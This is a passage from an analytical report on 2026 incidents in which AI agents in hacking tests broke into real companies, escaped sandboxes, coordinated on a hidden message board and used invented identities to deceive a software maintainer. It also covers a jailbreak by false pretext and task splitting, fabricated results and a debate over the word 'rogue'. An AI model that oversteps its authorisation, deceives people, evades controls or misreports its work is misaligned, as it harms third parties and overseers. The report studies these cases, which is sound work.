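Irregular's tests led to similar break-ins by other companies' models. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another organisation during a capture-the-flag test, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioning Meta's safeguards. In a statement reported in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a weakness in a third party's service. The harm is less clear, but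 Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed person who said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during tests in May. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, as in the Opus 4.7 incident, and Gemini guessed a password to get into the real company's systems. In the other two, it searched the web for the target's name, found login details belonging to other companies, and used them.

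Google said the model had stopped in all three cases. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Google also denied that the companies had suffered harm or that the model was misaligned. Anthropic took much the same position in July and later gave it up. Its experience with its research model suggests some caution, since a model that stops once may not stop the next time. In any case, Gemini had already used passwords without permission.

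Johnson (2026) reports in *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* that Irregular blamed "human oversight" and said that fully testing a model's abilities requires internet access. The company drew criticism for describing the affair as a single incident in one passage and as many incidents in another. A critic quoted by The Record replied that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He is right for the purpose of classifying the incidents, because the human error was the same each time but the models did different things once they were online.

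### A test with the internet left on deliberately

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access in one exercise so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

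Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. It tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When somebody publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a trap opened the code only inside a protected environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, although some actions had limited effects, and admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

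Anthropic's finding that its models had never tried to conceal evidence of their actions does not contradict this, because the company's assessment did not cover the AISI runs. But Mythos 5 was the model in both the assessment and the runs, and anyone who read only the assessment would have a milder picture of it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, but AISI acknowledges that its instructions did not forbid social engineering (manipulating people to get past security) or restrict how the agents used the internet. The agents broke a limit that AISI had assumed models with safety training would follow without a written rule.

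AISI's explanation also resembles OpenAI's. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could solve the exercise only by going outside the exercise's scope. In two of the three July cases, Anthropic's models looked elsewhere after they could not reach the practice target. Incidents at all three organisations therefore involved a blocked task and an available way around it. This cannot be the whole cause, because some of AISI's agents did the same things even though they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly.

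AISI's general security monitoring raised an alarm on 28 July, three days after the first of the actions, and staff shut down all the runs within an hour. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked; such a system might have blocked the behaviour earlier. AISI says the evidence so far is mixed on when the agent recognised that it was dealing with real people.

### Attacks that people directed

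In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic called the group behind it GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

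Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People intervened at perhaps four to six points in each intrusion to make the important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, and decided which stolen data to take. The campaign would look almost entirely autonomous if one counted only actions, so the share of the work done by a machine is a poor guide to who is in charge.

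The spies got round the model's refusals by claiming to work for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The model also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting login details that did not work. This malfunction hindered the people directing the attack.

Both here and in Anthropic's own tests, models carried out hacking tasks under a false description that made the tasks look acceptable. GTG-1002 lied to the model about being defenders, while Anthropic told its models in good faith that they were offline. The moral difference is in what the people intended, since only the spies wanted a real organisation to be robbed. A developer trying to fix the model has much the same problem in both cases, because the model relied on a description it could have questioned using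 the evidence around it.

In the GTG-1002 case, the answer to the first sorting question is clear because the spies ran the agents themselves, in breach of Anthropic's terms. The safeguards that failed were the model's refusals and any checks that might have spotted the accounts sooner. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its findings about two months later.

The security firm Dream reported another attack in August 2026, this time on a government, involving up to eight AI agents, 85 accounts and more than 2,500 personnel records. These figures give the scale of the attack but do not identify who directed it. A foreign intelligence service or a criminal seller would want government personnel records, so a human attacker is the natural presumption. The Hugging Face case shows why it should remain a presumption until someone traces the agents to their operator.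 In that case, the public knew for five days of a hostile AI attack by an unknown party, which turned out to be a company running a test.

### How long disclosure took

The delays before the public heard about these incidents have two parts that are easy to confuse: the time before anyone noticed an incident, and the time when someone knew about it but had not yet disclosed it.

Almost all of the delay in disclosing the three cases Anthropic published in July came before Anthropic noticed them. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic identified all three on 23 and 24 July, contacted Irregular and the victims on 27 July, and published three days later. The two victims it had reached by then had not detected anything. The January break-in went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for METR, and the public did not hear of it until at least seven months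 after it happened.

Irregular told the affected developers about the problem in late July, but Google confirmed the break-ins only on 18 September, about four months after they happened and after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. Google had notified the victims. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google's reason for not telling the public was that its safety checks had worked as intended. That is a strange standard to apply when a model has entered three companies' systems, and it would leave the public to rely on the developer's own opinion of its model.

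OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in ten days after the break-in began and one day after making the connection. It took longer to disclose earlier warnings that the agents had used other people's Hugging Face tokens in May, which it reported in its technical report of 26 August. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected with the July attack, but people who read only the July announcement could easily have thought the attack came without warning.

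One disclosure also led to others. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic's review, which uncovered the fault in Irregular's tests, and Irregular warned other developers within days. Meta made its announcement on 5 August. If OpenAI had said nothing, some of these cases might still be unread in the records, where several had been since the spring.

### Cases that fit neither description

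GTG-1002 is misuse by any reasonable definition. The Hugging Face attack is mostly autonomous misbehaviour, although people made it possible. The cases from Irregular's tests are harder to classify, because a person ordered an attack and a person left the connection open, but nobody asked for the attack that took place.

"Misuse" describes these incidents poorly because it suggests a harmful aim, and the testers wanted to measure a danger so that they could guard against it. "Rogue AI" is also a poor fit, since the models kept to the goal their operators had set. When a tester tells a model to attack a company by name and it attacks a company of that name, one could even argue that it followed its instructions. To call the attack uninstructed, an investigator has to rely on the implicit limits that the US definition of a control incident includes.

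Some of these cases are clearer than others. A shared name misled Gemini and Opus 4.7, and the testers could have prevented this by checking it. Mythos 5 did far more in Anthropic's test, including trying several times to find money for a phone number it needed to open an account. Anthropic said that a human participant would probably have realised by then that the exercise had become real. In AISI's test, the same model invented people to deceive a stranger. The further a model has to go beyond the obvious meaning of its task, the more the word "rogue" explains its behaviour and the less an open connection does.

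The table applies the three sorting questions to each case.

| Case | Who directed the harmful act? | Was it within what the operator had authorised? | What failed? | Delay | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | No person; agents gave one another tasks | No, it broke explicit instructions and technical barriers | Isolation, monitoring, and the decision to let an earlier run continue | 5 days until the victim's announcement, 10 until OpenAI's | Mostly autonomous misbehaviour |
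| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Testers ordered an attack on a fictional company; nobody meant the real one | No, but only by implication | The open connection, the missing list of targets, and the model's failure to check | Up to three and a half months | Neither fits cleanly |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the booby-trapped software | Nobody | No, but only by implication | The open connection, and the model's handling of evidence | Up to three and a half months | Neither, but closer to autonomous misbehaviour |
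| Anthropic's research model and the 9,000 scanned targets | Nobody | No, but only by implication | The open connection, and the model's slowness to recognise a real target | Up to three and a half months | Neither fits cleanly |
| Anthropic's early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Nobody | No, but only by implication | The open connection; Anthropic has studied the model's part less closely | At least seven months | Neither fits cleanly |
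| AISI's test, July 2026 | Nobody | No, but AISI had not written the limit down | Control of internet use, live monitoring, and a faulty prompt in some runs | Three days until detection | Mostly autonomous misbehaviour |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Nobody, on Meta's account | No | The open connection | Disclosed on 5 August 2026 | Neither fits cleanly |
| Google's Gemini, May 2026 | Testers ordered an attack on a fictional target; nobody meant the real companies | No, but Google denies misalignment | The open connection, and weak or exposed passwords | About four months | Neither fits cleanly |
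| GTG-1002, 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | Yes, the spies were the operators; the victims had not consented | The model's refusals and the detection of abusive accounts | About two months after Anthropic noticed | Misuse |
| The attack on a government reported by Dream | Presumably a human attacker | Presumably, if the attacker ran the agents | Protection of accounts and personnel records | Reported in August 2026 | Provisionally misuse |

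## Why companies, officials and reporters use the term

Within two days of OpenAI's announcement that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, news organisations in several countries reported that the company's models had "gone rogue". Many attributed the claim to OpenAI, though the company had used different wording. The order of publication gives a fair idea of where the term first appeared. Writers' reasons for using it are harder to establish because they seldom explain such choices.

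### One breach in many wordings

OpenAI (2026) titled its 21 July announcement "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title describes two companies cooperating over an "incident" and does not mention a break-in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also used the word "incident" on social media.

In a story carried by Fiji's national broadcaster as FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), Reuters paraphrased OpenAI as saying that an agent "went rogue during a security test" and managed to "escape containment". The words it quoted directly from OpenAI were "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". The headline of Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026), as printed in a Pakistani newspaper, put the phrase in quotation marks, as if OpenAI had used it.

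The German broadcaster DW's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) paraphrases Altman in the headline and quotes his actual words below it: "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models". Other headlines presented OpenAI's role differently. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* presents the company as confessing, while NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* presents it as making an excuse.

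Reporters therefore probably chose the word "rogue" themselves to describe facts that OpenAI had supplied. Only a few of them may have chosen it, since newspapers and broadcasters reprint agency stories, and DW's article credits three agencies. A handful of headlines are too few to establish how common the word was in the press or whether its use grew.

Other reporters covered the breach on the same day without using the term. Axios used the plain verb "caused" in its title, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), and The Record's story put OpenAI's models "behind" the breach. Kahn and Forlini (2026) also avoided "rogue" in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, though "secretly broke out" is not much calmer. The research firm Forrester pointed to the company rather than its models in *An AI Security Facepalm*, whose full title continues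 "OpenAI's Evaluation Became Hugging Face's Incident".

OpenAI's 38-page technical report of 26 August doesn't use the words "rogue" or "escape". OpenAI wrote that its models "circumvented controls", called their actions "unintended", and described them together as a "collective acting offensively without authorization". In the summary of their own report, Wijk and colleagues wrote of a "multi-day hack" and an "unsanctioned message board". CPO Magazine, a trade publication, covered their investigation and called the agents "rogue OpenAI agents" and the board "hidden". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the board "secret" and said "thousands" of agents had used it, although the investigators had counted about 1,200. Axios also warned that agents could "swarm and escape". "Swarm" at least has a documented origin, because some agents had used the word for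 themselves in their messages and reasoning text.

The sober texts also reflect choices about tone. Wijk and colleagues disclosed that they had edited their report for "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" after feedback from OpenAI. They also acknowledged that their drafting was influenced by a worry that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, though they stood by their conclusions. A text can also give machines human motives without calling them rogue. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that the agents "set their sights on" its internal networks and that the group "respected the agent's tactical command".

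### What "escaped" describes

"Escape" is arguably more accurate than "rogue", because security specialists have long used "sandbox escape" for code that gets out of an isolated environment. But the word does not specify which barrier was crossed, and OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, from the machine that hosted each sandbox, and from the internet. On 9 July one agent gained full control of its host machine. Another did the same that night, tried to reach the internet, ran into OpenAI's network controls and got round them through the package store.

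OpenAI's report describes commands and scripts reaching other companies' computers, but no model copying itself to them. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by shutting down its own test runs, which would not have stopped copies running elsewhere. But a reader could easily take "escaped" to mean that the model itself had left OpenAI's computers.

The term also inflates the number of agents said to have escaped. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains the breach to the public, states that 1,200 agents "broke out and started coordinating". The figure comes from Wijk and colleagues, who counted agents that took part in the message board. An agent could do that from inside its sandbox, using its ordinary permissions for installing software.

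Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* also said in its headline that the agent had left "escape plans for future models". The nearest match in OpenAI's technical report is key material and code that earlier agents had left in a store of temporary files. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found this material and used it to regain administrator access. It did help later agents, much as the headline suggests, but the report contains no evidence that the earlier agents intended this.

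### A short word with a story attached

"Rogue" is practical for reporters because it is short and readers already know it from "rogue trader" and "rogue employee". The official alternative, an agent that takes "significant uninstructed actions", is too long for a headline and means little without its definition.

The comparison with a disloyal employee fits the agents' position quite well, since they worked inside the company's network with credentials it issued. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents built their first message board with their ordinary shared login, without exploiting any flaw. The comparison is wrong about motive, since a rogue trader usually knows he is cheating his employer for his own benefit.

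Fiction also gives people a reason to use the term. In *R.U.R.*, the 1920 Czech play that introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and kill most of humanity. In later films, a computer deceives the people in charge of it or seizes control of their weapons. One of the July headlines about Hugging Face, "Humanity is no longer in control of its most awesome creation", would also fit *Frankenstein*. The physicist Stephen Hawking objected to such stories, saying that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". His description fits the agents better, since they were trying to pass a test. The influence of films on any particular reporter is only an inference, but it is documented for Trend Micro, which named HAL 9000 and Skynet as examples when it explained rogue AI to its customers.

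The storyline of revolt may explain why experts who agreed on most of the facts disagreed about the word "rogue". In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepted it for behaviour far outside what OpenAI had intended, provided that nobody took it to mean that the model had developed malicious goals. He added that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Facts that emerged later favour Hobbhahn's view, because each agent had been asked to exploit an assigned target, and Hugging Face's systems were not part of it. Woodward's objection still holds against the storyline of revolt. The magazine, which had used "rogue" in an earlier headline,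 noted that the word suggests rebellion or malice.

Some writers reserve "rogue" for the science-fiction case. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* called the breach a failure of safeguards and denied that "rogue AI agents are on the verge of taking over everything". A reader who understands the word this way will expect much more from a headline about a rogue agent in a security test than the article reports.

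Reporters who avoid the "rogue AI" storyline can make an agent's behaviour sound more innocent than it was. On 29 July, Fortune (2026) ran the subheading "The AI didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Four weeks later, OpenAI published reasoning text in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and noted that Hugging Face was an unrelated outside service. "Just completing a task" described the goal accurately but left out that some agents had recognised the problem and continued.

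"Rogue" is also useful because the older security words are misleading here. "Bug" suggests a program fault that an engineer can find and correct, and "attack" suggests an attacker who wanted the result. OpenAI found that such behaviour did not always fit its categories of safety and security incidents, and it is adding a procedure for "misalignment" to its plan for responding to AI safety incidents. The lack of a category may help explain why, in early July, the leaders handling what looked like an ordinary security incident did not grasp the significance of the agents' message board, which another team had noticed in May.

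Other short labels are available. The programmer Simon Willison files such cases on his blog under "accidental cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026). The phrase conveys that harm was done and that nobody ordered it, without suggesting rebellion. But "accidental" sounds too mild for an agent that continued after noting that it had no permission.

### What security companies gain

A security company can profit from giving a threat a new name, because customers may then look for a new product. Trend Micro's opening article of 2024 fits this explanation closely. The company conceded that fraudsters and organised criminals were behind most of the AI threats then in the headlines, but claimed that experts were focusing their long-term attention on rogue AI. It said rogue AI was "already here" and would spread as agents did, and that "Trend is early to market with a systemic view of this issue". Its remedies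 were familiar, such as encryption, authentication, monitoring and strict limits on access.

These sentences show how Trend Micro presented the threat to potential customers. Its researchers may still have believed the danger was real, and the events of 2026 made their interest in agents look reasonable. The commercial motive is an inference, but an easy one because the article names the market.

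Other companies fit the explanation less well. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, the security firm Bitdefender published *OpenAI's AI "goes rogue" and hacks Hugging Face* by the security writer Graham Cluley (2026). Cluley used the phrase in the title and text, then argued against it, writing that OpenAI had failed to isolate its tests and should be held accountable. The phrase probably helped attract readers who had seen it elsewhere, but he did not follow it with a sales pitch. He advised companies that test dangerous abilities to disconnect the network, which requires no new product. He also warned that AI security tools might fail when a company needed them most, as happened to Hugging Face when commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

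In The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight*, the reporter uses "rogue" throughout, but none of the security executives use it in their quoted remarks, although they had something to sell. Santanu Dutt of Zscaler said that no human team could watch every login around the clock but that "a well-deployed AI defence system" could spot unusual behaviour as it happened. The article's bullet-point summary, which the newspaper labels as AI-generated, also uses "rogue AI", so the word can now spread without a writer choosing it.

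Commercial interest may explain why so many firms comment on these incidents, but it explains less well why they use the word "rogue", since a company can sell AI defences just as easily by warning of criminals who use AI. OpenAI avoids the word in its technical report, but it predicts that attackers will copy the agents' methods and recommends "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". It also advises organisations to test their systems continuously with AI agents of their own, which could bring it business because it sells the models to run them.

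### Whether the word helps developers

Critics of AI companies suspect that the companies benefit from the word "rogue". A machine that breaks out of a secure test sounds powerful, which makes the company that built it look good. The word also suggests that the machine acted on its own, so the machine seems responsible rather than the company. The AI researcher Eryk Salvaggio, whom Cluley quoted, complained that the phrase lets people "skip the part where OpenAI manually removed its cybersecurity blocks".

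OpenAI's texts contain something like boasting. The company referred to "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in its first announcement and wrote in its technical report that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments". Woodward, however, said that the agent had invented no wholly new method of hacking, although its ability to combine several weaknesses stood out.

But a company that sells agents to businesses has little reason to advertise that those agents disobey, and much of OpenAI's report is meant to reassure. OpenAI calls the breach "an outlier scenario" and stresses that the tests lacked the safeguards on its public products. In a test it designed after the breach, models were over a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. These are OpenAI's own results, and it describes some of them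 as preliminary. OpenAI seems to have wanted customers to see the behaviour as contained and correctable, the opposite of what "rogue" conveys.

Anyone who suspects that developers want an excuse also has to account for what OpenAI admitted. Axios based a story about missed warnings on OpenAI's own report. In that report, OpenAI also states that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

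The report traces the behaviour to OpenAI's training. In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the machine, used the browser to gain the same control, and changed the time. Training rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. A company that wanted to present its model as solely to blame would not need to publish that its training had rewarded such conduct.

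This evidence weakens the excuse theory but does not rule it out. OpenAI could not keep quiet, because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and the outside investigators were publishing on the same day. Being open about technical faults can also protect a company's reputation, and OpenAI still attributed the breach to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

Other developers' first explanations also support this view. Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test set-up, Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Google denied that Gemini was misaligned. A company that wants to keep selling a model has reason to prefer "misconfiguration" to "rogue", because a configuration is easier to fix than a model and may be someone else's fault.

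"Rogue" is more useful to companies affected by an incident that another firm's agents caused. In Modal's case, the agents had run commands through an application that a Modal customer had left open to anyone. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that "the rogue agent" had used the application and that Modal's own platform had not been compromised. OpenAI's report supports his claim about the platform. Bubna acknowledged the human part in the incident by mentioning that the customer had left the application open, but the word "rogue" still distanced his company from the agent.

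### Officials and campaigners

Where their wording can be checked, officials used "rogue" less than news coverage suggests. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) does not use the word in its title, introduction or definitions. The agencies wrote of incidents in which systems "do not act as intended or authorized". Four days after they published the document, SecurityWeek covered it under the headline *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). TechRadar also used "rogue" in its headline.

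The agencies do not explain their choice, but investigators need a definition they can use to decide a case. They can compare an action with the agent's instructions and look for signs of an attacker, but they cannot tell from a log whether an agent was "rogue". Townsend's wording is also understandable, because "SI control incident" would puzzle most readers.

The Straits Times reported that Anthony Albanese, Australia's prime minister, had revealed in September that "a rogue OpenAI bot" had breached a database in the country's health system. This is the newspaper's paraphrase, so Albanese may not have used the word "rogue". He had reason to complain however the bot was described, because OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not tell the Australian authorities until 10 September.

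Campaigners for regulation can use the term to convey urgency, but they can also make their case without it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the Hugging Face breach by saying that AI was developing "with no real regulations to keep us safe". That complaint would apply equally if a criminal had used the same models.

The phrase "warning shot" has spread more widely among people who want action. OpenAI used it to argue for more investment in safeguards and for "pacing capabilities when needed". The security company Rapid7 had already used it in July in *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), suggesting that agents might now behave "less like a tool". Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, called the breach "a major warning shot" on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and added that it "might be the last one we get". This was her personal view,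 expressed in much stronger language than the report she had helped to write.

Like "rogue", "warning shot" is a metaphor that implies intention, because somebody has to fire the shot. But it directs attention to what people should do next, whereas "rogue" describes the machine. That may be why both a developer and its critics could adopt "warning shot".

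## Whether the term moves responsibility away from people

The sentence "an AI agent went rogue and hacked a company" attributes every action to the agent and leaves out the people who set its goal, gave it network access and dismissed the alarms. Critics of the term fear that readers will blame the machine and forget those people. Reporters rather than developers seem to have introduced the term after the Hugging Face break-in, but the objection still applies because developers can benefit from the excuse.

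*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) distinguishes verbs that people associate with human activity, as in "AI is crafting content" rather than "AI is producing content", from sentences that present AI as the doer rather than as a tool someone uses. "Going rogue" combines both features and also implies wrongdoing.

### What the critics think readers miss

In *‘Going rogue’*, Fortune editor Kamal Ahmed (2026) argues that the phrase is convenient for AI companies because human responsibility fades once the public believes that agents act autonomously. He objects to "escape" and "hallucinate" for the same reason, because they make a fault sound like human conduct. He offers no evidence that the public has come to believe agents act autonomously.

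The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more concerned that the language produces bad explanations. One essay he criticized, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, described OpenAI's agents as three "secret AI civilizations" that rose and fell within three months. Furze reports in *Rogue AI* that Seth objected that such writing distracts from the poor isolation that made the break-in possible, misleads people about why the agents acted as they did, and encourages arguments for AI rights. Misleading people about the agents' behavior has practical consequences, because a manager who reads only that the agents were desperate won't know to remove the many impossible tasks they were given.

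Kate Crawford, who researches AI at the University of Southern California, worries that responsibility will get lost among companies. Ahmed quotes her phrase "accountability laundering", which she used at a trade conference in Barcelona earlier in 2026. She described a shell game in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible. Companies can avoid responsibility this way without using the word "rogue", as Meta did when it blamed a "misconfiguration" by its test supplier.

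Other critics blame particular human decisions. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a professor of computing at Columbia University, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said they communicated because they were rewarded for it, and that no security engineer would have allowed such lax isolation. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, of the security firm SentinelOne, called the Hugging Face break-in negligence rather than a case of a super-capable AI going rogue. He sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so he has no obvious reason to be hard on the company.

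Juhan Lepassaar, head of the EU Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA), says in ERR News' *EU cybersecurity chief* that a human always directs an agent's actions, because a human created the parameters within which it operates. He thinks the "back doors" that agents exploit are overly flexible instructions. He believes that AI companies have all the tools they need to control their systems, and that their leaders' warnings to the United Nations sounded like an attempt to shift responsibility onto someone else.

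Lepassaar uses "directed" very loosely, to cover both setting an agent's limits badly and ordering a break-in. An investigator who used the word this way could not separate the haulage firm's payroll accident from the theft with a stolen password. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that better instructions would help with some models more than others. Lepassaar's point about isolation is better supported, since Anthropic believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented all its break-ins.

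### Acts that nobody requested

Seth told the BBC that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". His claim is defensible for Opus 4.7, whose testers had ordered an attack on a fictional company with the same name as a real one. It does not fit the UK AI Security Institute's test, in which an agent invented identities to press a stranger to accept malicious code. In a statement that Ahmed quotes, the institute said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". The institute had not forbidden such deception in writing, but the lack of a written ban does not explain why the agent deceived anyone.

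Furze concludes that the systems are "working exactly as designed". He relies partly on Anthropic's statement that its incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, a defence that Anthropic later largely withdrew. An article in Just Security, by contrast, treats the incidents as real-world evidence of misalignment and of failures among interacting agents. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all entered real companies' systems during hacking tests. Correcting the settings would solve the problem if wrong settings were the whole explanation, but if the models share a tendency to look for a way round when a task is blocked, that tendency will remain and may reappear wherever somebody leaves another gap.

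This recurrence across four companies is weaker evidence than it appears, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had all used tests from the same supplier, and every model had been told to hack something. Two cases that began with ordinary tasks are therefore useful. OpenAI traced its trouble to an agent that tried to get round internet controls while working on a spreadsheet. Furze writes that, at home, he asked Claude Code to post drafts to his website, forgetting that the machine did not have the password. The agent opened a browser, requested a login link, fetched the link from his email account and created a new password with full permissions. Furze blames himself for permissions he had forgotten granting, and says he had allowed every step but never imagined the sequence.

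Two anecdotes cannot establish how often this happens, but they show that an agent can behave this way without being told to hack anything.

Such a tendency does not excuse the developer. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded an agent for getting around an obstacle, so the company's choice of rewards was one of the causes. It can therefore be true both that the agents did what they were trained to do, as Misra claims, and that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face.

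### The owner of a dangerous animal

Lawyers are used to dealing with harm that nobody ordered. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compares the developer to someone who keeps a tiger in an unlocked cage. The owner did not intend the tiger to hurt anyone but knew that it could, so he is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. Nelson was not sure that AI models were as dangerous as tigers. His example shows that the person in charge can be negligent, meaning that he took too little care beforehand, even when nobody instructed the harmful act.

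In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that developers of the most advanced AI should face the same strict liability as keepers of wild animals. Those keepers must pay for the kind of harm that makes such animals dangerous, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Negligence law would instead require a victim to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing a model, which is difficult when the developer holds the evidence and cannot itself verify whether the model is aligned.

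Weil thought OpenAI's precautions "not obviously careless". OpenAI had written rules against such conduct, trained its models to follow them and isolated the test. But he wrote within days of the company's first announcement, before it disclosed the warnings it had missed. The case for negligence is now stronger, although a court would still have to decide what a careful developer would have done. Later victims may find negligence easier to prove. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo says that now that such an incident has happened, it should not be so hard to prove that a developer could have foreseen one.

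Weil also compares agents with employees. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. In his example, a nightclub must pay if a bouncer breaks a customer's arm by using too much force at the door, but not if the bouncer leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. Courts do not treat AI systems as employees. Weil thinks that if they did, OpenAI would probably be liable, because its agents were pursuing the test score it had assigned them. An agent pursuing its own goals would be more like the bouncer who left his post. Under such a rule, a developer would have a financial reason to claim that its agent had rebelled, although the evidence from 2026 would not support that claim.

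### Experiments on wording and blame

Researchers can test whether wording changes blame by describing the same event to different people in different words. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an early experiment of this kind, run on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about a picture that someone had made with AI. Some were told that an artist had used the AI as a tool, and others that the AI was itself an artist.

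Describing the AI as an agent led participants to assign more responsibility to the AI and less to the artist who had used it, but also more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. The reported statistics imply about 320 participants and differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which are fairly small. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, the agent description again led them to assign less to the artist and more to the technologist.

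In a security incident, the business running an agent would correspond to the artist, and the agent's developer to the technologist. Agent language might then help the business and hurt the developer, which is the opposite of what Ahmed fears. But Epstein and colleagues cautioned that their two descriptions differed both in how independently the AI behaved and in how human the language was, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

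Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to changing only the wording. They had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a system whose dangerous advice about treating a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the instrument version the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately on scales from 1 to 100.

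Petersen and Almor concluded that the agent wording led all participants to hold the company less responsible, and led those with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible, but the averages do not show this. The company's mean rating was 72.1 with the agent wording and 69.3 with the instrument wording, and the AI's ratings were 49.9 and 49.1. The reported effects appeared only in a statistical model that accounted for participants' experience with AI, where the p-value for the company was 0.036. Using the model was reasonable because many ratings clustered at 0, 50 and 100, but the company's median rating was also slightly higher with the agent wording. Because the result depends so much on the method of analysis, it gives little support to the claim that the choice of verb protects companies from blame.

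People's beliefs about an AI may affect whom they blame more than the grammar of a sentence does. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who perceived a mind in an AI blamed it more and held the company less accountable.

The facts of the case also affect how people assign blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026) showed this in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, using a story about hacked bank accounts. They varied who chose the hacking and asked about 160 people in Britain and the United States to rate the blame on scales from 0 to 100. The table gives the average ratings.

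| What happened in the story | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 87 | 47 |
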